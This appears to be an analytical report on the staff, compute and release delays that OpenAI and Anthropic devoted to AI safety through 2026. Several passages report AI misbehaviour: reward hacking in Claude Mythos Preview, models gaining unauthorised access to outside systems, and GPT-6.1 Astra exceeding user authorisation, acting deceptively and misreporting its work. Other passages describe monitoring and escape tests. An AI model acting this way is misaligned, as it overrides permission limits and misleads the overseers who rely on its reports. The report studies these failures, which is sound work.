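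According to these people, the team received far less compute than it expected in the company's quarterly budget. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

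Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever stopped working with the team, leaving it with no one senior enough to argue successfully for its share of compute. He left the company in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months into its four-year project, and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs.

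Several US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. The letter from Senator Schatz's office also asked what steps OpenAI was taking and, if it did not plan to keep the promise, what percentage of its compute went to safety. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the commitment over multiple years, and that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not only one team. OpenAI did not state how much compute it had used so far.

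The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's account, since OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described that work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI later counted the product work towards the 20%, it weakened the promise.

The only public estimate of what the team received comes from a New Yorker investigation. Tech Brew summarises its finding as around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This is much less than even the modest interpretation in the example above, where an even spread would have given safety 5% in the first year, the only one in which the team existed. Old chips also do less work per hour, so a percentage based on the number of chips would overstate what the team could do with them.

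OpenAI could still say that it has not broken the literal promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams' work may count. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI never gave the amount in chip-hours, a schedule or a definition of the work that counted. But the people doing the research reasonably expected much more compute than they got.

### The proposal to spend a third

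In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which would make safety funding comparable to capabilities funding.

They argued that larger models and more compute will not by themselves solve problems such as overseeing systems that know more than their supervisors, or understanding how a model reaches its answers. These problems need dedicated research, and perhaps breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. They thought far too few people were working on them, and estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. A Georgetown University study found a similar figure of 2%, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Among papers by American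 authors from 2017 to 2021, the share was 5%. But companies do not publish all their safety research, so paper counts are only a rough guide to their effort.

A budget share measures money spent, and a leading lab may spend most of its money on chips. The hypothetical lab with a $10 billion budget would have to spend about $3.3 billion on safety. Moving all 1,000 of its staff to safety work would bring safety to only about 15% of the budget unless the lab also gave that work more compute. Some safety research depends more on expertise than on chips, so a company could end up running wasteful experiments to meet the quota.

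A company could also reach a third with fairly little extra spending by relabelling its human feedback training, ordinary security and product monitoring as safety work. A quota doesn't limit capability work, because a lab whose budget triples can triple its spending on capabilities and still give a third to safety.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer to shift resources only in response to danger. If slowing AI development became necessary, they would first define a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Only after a company exceeded that threshold would the government encourage it to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids imposing a large burden if the danger never appears. But a company that started to expand its safety research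 only at the threshold might wait years for results.

The Superalignment team's experience is a good argument for some fixed minimum, because the team had to compete for chips every quarter and its managers could always find a more urgent use for them. Restricting a dangerous model does not solve this problem, because the company may give the freed chips to other models. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall in Astra's compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A modest minimum, with a narrow definition of safety work, would probably be easier to defend than a third of everything. It would have to be added to the rules about safeguards without replacing them.

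### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In its Roadmap, Anthropic promises results in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and it has often stated how confident it is of meeting these goals. It does not promise a budget or say how many people or chips it will use.

The company wants the Roadmap to create pressure to meet its goals, because many of them require cooperation between departments that do not report to each other. The public version leaves out some details that would help attackers or competitors. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full text, so many people could tell if a manager let a goal slip.

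Anthropic's goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards shows how well it can work to set a target for results instead of compute. The company wanted an internal method at least as good as all its bug bounty participants together at getting around its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in February the company had only "moderate confidence" of success. By October it had an automated system, which it tested on eight questions against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic could have met a compute quota even if the system had found nothing.

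The results on other goals were less clear. One security project was to simulate, on a very small scale, how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including physical controls. In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts but had put other work ahead of the physical controls. It also completed a report on how long to keep customers' data, then decided not to set the follow-up goal it had planned. It said it was pursuing a major project on the subject anyway and that a public deadline would not help.

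The alignment goal fared worst. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. It also planned to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, for example by seeing whether its methods could detect models it had deliberately misaligned. The check of the training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It tested its alignment arguments and published the results, but less extensively than it had intended. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

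Dropping a check that finds nothing new may be sensible, but this one could have missed the same problems as the earlier reviews. After the retirement, alignment was the only one of the four areas without a dated goal of its own, though it still had a continuing plan to keep the public constitution up to date. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's evidence about misalignment the next day.

Anthropic's remaining goals include a broad improvement in security by July 2027. By January 2027, it also wants to finish its logging of AI development and have a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human help. It says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them, but it chooses the goals and decides when to retire them.

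Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic keeps the goals out of the policy itself because it changes them often. The Roadmap records those changes, which is how outsiders know that the alignment goal lapsed. But they cannot tell from a promise of results whether Anthropic could have met its goals sooner with more people or chips.

### Published figures and outside estimates

The best figure for compute comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists compute allocation as one of three things that companies should measure. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI agents, the share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*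 (2026) gives the week as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluations as examples of the safety work.

Anthropic calls these figures conservative, which is fair given how it treats work that serves both purposes. But they cover only one week, and the company's largest training runs may have used more or less compute than usual that week, which would skew the share. Anthropic plans to let its embedded outside evaluators monitor such measurements, which would make a regular series much more convincing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have published a comparable share.

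The broadest estimate of safety staff comes from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is at most about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources after the companies declined to give their own numbers.

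The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai counted some people on temporary fellowships and some bug bounty participants, but it probably missed employees whose profiles don't describe their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low, and again declined to provide better ones. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. That is plausible, since the invented lab had a similar gap between its share of safety staff (15%) and the share of working time spent on safety (23.5%). Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a count.

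A narrower definition of safety staff gives much smaller numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term dangers of highly capable AI were still at the company (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His estimate leaves out staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products, so it cannot be compared directly with Glass.ai's.

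No leading developer is known to publish the share of its budget that goes to safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has promised large sums, but this is charitable spending, separate from the company's research budget. It pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" in October 2025 and planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across several areas, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). AI resilience includes model safety, but also protection for young users and preparation for natural epidemics. In 2024, two AI safety grants worth $1.95 million made up about a quarter of the $7.6 million the foundation gave away.

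The companies do not publish the share of working time spent on safety either. That figure would include the time of engineers who work on safety for part of the week, but it would depend on how they described their own work.

Compute is probably the easiest resource to audit, because computers can log every job they run. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a detailed version in which each company would log its jobs and their chip-hours in a database. They concede that a company could cheat the basic version, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies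 tried hard to mislead the auditors. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, an audit could detect a large shift towards safety, but it could not reliably distinguish a company that uses 6% of its compute for safety from one that uses almost none.

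## What safety requirements have cost in staff, compute and time

A safety requirement can move people and chips to safety work even without a quota. If a company forbids a training run until a safeguard is ready, the people who would have worked on the run have less to do, and the quickest way for them to get back to the run is to finish the safeguard.

A hypothetical lab has 100 engineers who train models and 20 who build safeguards. It needs a new safeguard that takes 600 engineer-weeks, which would take the safeguard team 30 weeks. If training has to wait and all 120 engineers help, the work takes five weeks. In that time the training engineers contribute 500 engineer-weeks, about half of what the safeguard team does in a year. The real gain would be smaller, because pretraining specialists have to learn security work first and some tasks can't be split among 120 people.

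The requirement does much less for safety if the blocked staff can join another project that advances capabilities. Similarly, most of the OpenAI compute freed by restricting Astra in August went to other models. A company can prevent staff from moving this way by setting exit criteria, conditions that a team has to meet before it returns to its usual work, as Anthropic did in spring 2026.

### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and security drive

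Most of what is known about Anthropic's measures comes from its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview because of signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task. The model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

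Anthropic has not said what the three lost days cost. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If the Mythos run used a tenth of that, the three days cost roughly $15 million. Good monitoring can recover some of its own cost by catching problems early. The delay would have cost much more if Anthropic had noticed the problem only late in training, as it did with Claude Sonnet 3.7's reward hacking.

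The next measure concerned RL environments, which consist of the tasks a model practises on, the tools it may use and the method of scoring it. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated reviews flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and the backlog was growing. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Companies try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

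In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, which is not the same as pausing RL training. One group of engineers rebuilt the underlying software while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Every repaired environment also needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

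Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the new checks as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A rule that blocks work until someone clears a flag gives people an incentive to decide there is no problem, as well as to fix one. Anthropic said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A separate security drive, which also began in early April, moved the most staff. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Security took priority over other work, including research, wherever necessary. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated researchers out of pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security. Product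 teams stopped developing most new features.

Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other changes, the teams reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were.

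Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse behaviour, and ran an experiment that partly supports this. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model would take harmful actions, including attacks on outside systems, to succeed at a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better.

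This is good evidence that faulty environments can make a model dangerous. But the experiment probably exaggerates what would have happened without the freeze, because it concentrated the worst environments, while the production mix consisted mostly of ones that Anthropic had not flagged. Anthropic would probably have repaired some environments even if it cared only about sales, since broken tasks waste training and customers don't want a coding agent that fakes its test results.

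### The staff moves of November 2026

Anthropic announced another round of staff moves on 30 November. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models). Anthropic was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical team leaders.

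At the same time, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model. According to Global News, Amodei said the delay had helped the company move more staff to security and monitoring.

A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But the November moves would roughly double the company's full-time safety staff if Glass.ai's earlier count of 119 is right. Anthropic considers that count far too low, and a higher one would make the increase proportionally smaller.

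A safety team's senior leaders may matter more than its headcount. OpenAI's Superalignment team had trouble getting chips partly because it had lost the only person senior enough to argue for them. A team leader who used to run part of pretraining will know which resources the company can spare and will be harder for other managers to refuse.

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The total shows that staff did a lot of work, but it is a poor measure of how much safer the company became, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

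### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring requires compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. RL requires a great deal of inference, because a model has to attempt many tasks before the company can train it on the results. The 20% does not apply to the compute used for pretraining or for updating the model's weights after those attempts, because neither is inference.

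If 30 of every 100 chips run inference that the company monitors, monitoring takes another 6 chips (20% of 30), an overhead of 6% of the company's compute. If only 5 chips run monitored inference, the overhead is 1%. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed what share of its compute runs monitored inference.

Some coverage has confused the two percentages. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly gives the overhead relative to the monitored workloads, but then calls it "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". The overhead is also unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute, since monitoring is ongoing and uses more compute when OpenAI runs its models more.

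OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on the internal deployments and RL runs it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all inference in which Astra uses tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson linked the added compute to internal research. eWeek reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost directly on to customers. The monitoring therefore seems to draw mainly on chips that could otherwise be used for research experiments.

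The system saves compute by working in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI could reduce the overhead by building more efficient detectors, which would be an improvement, or by investigating fewer suspicious cases, which might let dangerous behaviour through. Either change would lower the percentage, so the percentage alone is not enough to tell which one happened, and a company with a higher overhead is not necessarily safer.

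Anthropic also monitors on a large scale but has not given a comparable figure for the resources this takes. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

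OpenAI also paused many research workloads under its new security rules, including both safety and capability experiments, until engineers could move them to more isolated environments. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move, so safety's share of the compute in use may have risen for a while.

### Temporary moves, trade secrets and self-reporting

Anthropic's move of 150 product engineers to its spring security drive was temporary and does not by itself show a lasting change in priorities. If all 150 had spent three months on the drive, they would have done about as much work as 38 people permanently assigned to security would do in a year. Those 38 people would be 0.7% of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had by September. This estimate leaves out the researchers, whose number Anthropic did not give, and any revenue lost because new features came late, so the full cost was higher,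 perhaps by a lot.

A permanent team would probably have been better in some ways, because it could have started before the problem became urgent and would have kept its expertise when the reassigned staff went back to building products. Anthropic also admits that the spring drive missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and the incidents it reported in July happened in that kind of evaluation. But at its peak, a temporary move can be much larger than a permanent one, which helps when a company has a specific weakness to repair.

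Some of this work was not aimed at preventing severe harm. Reliability and privacy are ordinary product concerns, so 150 is an upper limit on the number of product engineers who moved to safety. Security work also protects trade secrets, so it is weak evidence of a company's motive. In November Anthropic set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, which make it harder to steal both the weights and the technology behind them. Mathur reports that the company plans to move more research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

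The motive matters a great deal for judging whether the company will give up money for safety, but less for judging how well the weights are protected, since a locked cluster stops a thief whatever the motive. Amodei claims that Anthropic has sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for safety "at many points". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost. At other times, he says, it does not, or circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious from outside.

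The spring drive could be an example of either. Anthropic put security ahead of research and new products, which is a sacrifice for a company in a close race. But it also had a model that attackers wanted to steal, and a theft would have hurt the business badly.

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported their own figures, and both gain from appearing careful. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that the two seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a better model. They therefore have a reason to publicise how many people they move to safety work and say less about how many move back. A regular count of staff by type of work would show moves in both directions.

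### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had a different incentive when it wrote its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so companies usually protect themselves by listing everything that might go wrong.

In its draft IPO filing, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It also said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute and skilled researchers as well as money. The draft did not disclose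 how much Anthropic spent on safety research.

Published figures allow a rough upper limit on Anthropic's spending on compute for safety research. In a sample week in July, 6% of the company's research compute went to safety. If that share held throughout the first half of 2026, safety research used less than $540 million of compute. That limit is 6% of the whole $8.95 billion computing and infrastructure bill, much of which paid for serving customers rather than research. It is about 3% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in those six months. It excludes salaries, most security work, and compute that served safety and capabilities equally.

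The public version of the prospectus, filed on 26 October, was more specific about delays, saying that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. Anthropic also acknowledged that stronger safeguards could harm its competitive position by delaying new models. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic told investors that new models drive both usage and revenue, and that staying at the frontier depends partly on releasing them steadily, so a month's delay can be expensive. But the warning is about what could happen, and Anthropic did not estimate how much revenue the delay would cost.

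Anthropic estimated in its filing that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, based on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and, according to Mowshowitz, $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so stricter safeguards that sped up enforcement would lose it some of that revenue. Only part of the loss would be a cost of safety, however, because many violations may have nothing to do with severe harm.

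Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have published comparable figures for staff moved to safety work, the overhead of monitoring or revenue lost to safeguards. The nearest equivalent is the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Wang and Soni counted about 38 pages of risk factors in its 277-page main text, against roughly 80 of 261 in Anthropic's draft. These counts reflect how the two companies present themselves more than what either spends, particularly since SpaceX's prospectus also covers its rocket business. Google and Meta have such large businesses outside AI that even an expensive safety measure at their labs might not show up in their accounts.

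Critics disagree about what the prospectus reveals. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic presented the training delay to investors as a risk before its listing, and to the public as safety leadership afterwards. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did change its schedule, because a false statement would be legally risky, but notes that no outsider saw the original. Mowshowitz thinks that when addressing investors, Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both could be right, since Anthropic has reason to make its sacrifices sound small to shareholders and large to everyone else.

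## Releases that were held back or restricted

A company that withholds a finished model gives up immediate income. The practice is older than the frameworks. In 2019, OpenAI called GPT-2, an early language model, too dangerous to release in full, according to Tech Trenches. Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted or held back releases several times, sometimes because a framework required it and sometimes because managers chose to.

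### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. Its testers had found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Kaplan told TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

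There was no known delay. The model went on sale with the safeguards already running, as RSP 2.2 required for a model that Anthropic could not show to be far enough below the threshold. The company had been preparing for at least seven months. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan with four layers of protection against misuse:

- access rules that depend on who the customer is
- classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time
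- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model
- a procedure for quickly fixing new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

This is good evidence for the "forcing function" Anthropic hoped for. The company knew a future model would need these safeguards and had them ready when the model arrived.

But Anthropic also made the requirement easier to meet eight days before the release, when version 2.2 took effect and relaxed the security standard on insiders.

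Obsolete also objected that Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to define early-warning tests for ASL-4 before training a model that needed ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, the policy described only the capabilities that would require ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". This mattered because Anthropic had to rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, and outsiders had no tests fixed in advance to check that conclusion against.

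### OpenAI's first High classification in biology

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software to complete tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. The company said it did this as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High-capability model, so it launched ChatGPT agent with extra protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and automated monitoring of conversations about biology. The company had time to prepare because it had expected its coming models to probably reach High, as it warned in June, and there was no known delay.

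These two cases were fairly easy tests of the frameworks. Very few customers pay for help with dangerous pathogens, so the companies lose little business by blocking such answers, though doing so annoys some biologists. Both companies also took on a similar burden at almost the same time, so neither gained much advantage over the other.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was a harder case because the dangerous ability was close to the one customers most wanted. A model that is very good at writing and understanding code also tends to be good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

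Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, 99% of them still unpatched, according to AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. It also produced a working exploit for Firefox in 72% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for its predecessor. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, many of them through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers could use them. It also donated $100 million in credits for using the model. An unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

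Two months later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Anthropic's figures are better evidence of a jump in exploiting flaws than in finding them. The Firefox result measures exploitation directly, but the number of flaws a model finds also depends on how much computing time its developer spends looking, and other tools might have found many of the same flaws.

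Restricting the model gave defenders some time to patch their systems before models with similar abilities became common. This helped only if they could fix flaws about as fast as the model found them, and the 99% figure shows how much work remained.

Anthropic ended the hold on 9 June by releasing Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model.

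Fable 5 also passes requests connected with distillation (training another model on its answers) to a weaker model. That protects Anthropic's business at least as much as the public. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had not made it clear enough to users when they were getting the weaker model, and that it changed course within days after criticism that it was quietly downgrading their requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argued that one misplaced element can be damning for an otherwise comprehensive safety policy.

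Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Within days of the launch, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026). The RSP did not require this second hold, and Anthropic's management did not choose it. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic later added new safeguards and restored access.

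Anthropic's management chose to impose the first of these restrictions. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has no cybersecurity threshold, so it did not require Anthropic to withhold a model because of its hacking ability.

### What the Mythos hold cost

In October, Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for safety for four months, from February to June (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He estimated that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches).

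The hold was probably shorter than four months. Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview in February, when it discarded three days of RL, and any company needs time to test a new model and prepare its launch. The public part of the hold, from announcement to general release, lasted two months.

Anthropic does seem to have had a lead, though. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. If it did, Anthropic's lead lasted about five months after it announced Mythos Preview, and the general public could use a model of that class for less than three of those months.

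By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic mostly gave up sales rather than research, because the limit on outside customers did not stop its own staff from using the model. It also had other products to sell. On 16 April it released Claude Opus 4.7, while acknowledging that Mythos Preview was more broadly capable (Quartz, 2026). The hold was still a real sacrifice, because customers who wanted the best available model could not buy it from Anthropic for two months.

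### GPT-6 Astra's delayed release

OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's, has cybersecurity thresholds. In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Over the following weeks, it "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse by hackers and unauthorised actions by the model.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and at first offered it only to businesses so that they could fix their own vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. OpenAI also stated that the safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's condition for release.

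OpenAI provides the clearest case of a framework delaying a valuable product. The company had a model that it considered the best in the world, but its framework required better safeguards, so it built them before the launch. The framework had not specified in advance what safeguards a Critical model needs, so OpenAI decided for itself when it had waited long enough.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October and to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

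Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had failed two standards, staying within what users had authorised it to do and clearly reporting the work it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Internal tests also showed that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some cases the model tried to use external tools even when that could create safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

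The model was less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became hard, and this improvement probably made these problems worse. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes a trade-off between persistence and unauthorised behaviour. For example, if a model needs a file it has no permission to open, a lazy model stops and tells the user, while a persistent one may look for another way to open it. If it then leaves that step out of its report, the user has no reason to check.

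OpenAI made the announcement at a bad time, a day before its annual developer conference. But its executives were also due at the White House the next day to discuss AI safety, so the company had something to gain from showing restraint.

No clause in the Preparedness Framework clearly required this hold. The framework has no threshold for dishonesty or for exceeding instructions, and it covers related abilities only as subjects for research. OpenAI could have argued that a model with Astra's hacking skills needs strong protection against its own misbehaviour, which the framework requires for cybersecurity. Jain instead cited the company's "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment".

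OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the middle of November, so customers got an improved Astra at most about seven weeks later than planned. By then, the company had tightened its process. In its 18 November post, OpenAI said it believed the responsible approach was to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their isolated environments or contact agents they should not be able to reach, and it monitors all internal use that involves tools.

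These changes should help the company catch a model like GPT-6.1 earlier and limit any damage it does. But they tighten the rules for every new model, which does not by itself show how much better GPT-6.2 is at staying within its instructions or reporting on its work.

### Anthropic's hold in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The company will hold some of these models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic announced a separate delay to its next pretraining run at the same time.

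Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei said holding back models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays". The cost is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it already had very strong models on sale when it announced the hold. It has not said when the hold will end or how well its misuse detection must perform.

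Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposes, and does not attribute them to the RSP. The RSP prohibits releasing a model whose classifiers fall below the policy's minimum for biological and chemical weapons, but Anthropic has not given that as its reason.

### Whether the frameworks caused the holds

| Model | Length of hold | What ended it | Did a framework require it? |
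|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No known delay | ASL-3 safeguards were ready at launch | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No known delay | Biology safeguards were ready at launch | Yes, once OpenAI treated the model as High |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Two months from its announcement, or four by Amodei's count | Fable 5, which passes risky requests to a weaker model | No |
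| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | About four weeks | OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra took its place in November | No clear requirement |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Still in force in early December | Nothing yet; Anthropic wants better detection and prevention of misuse | None cited |

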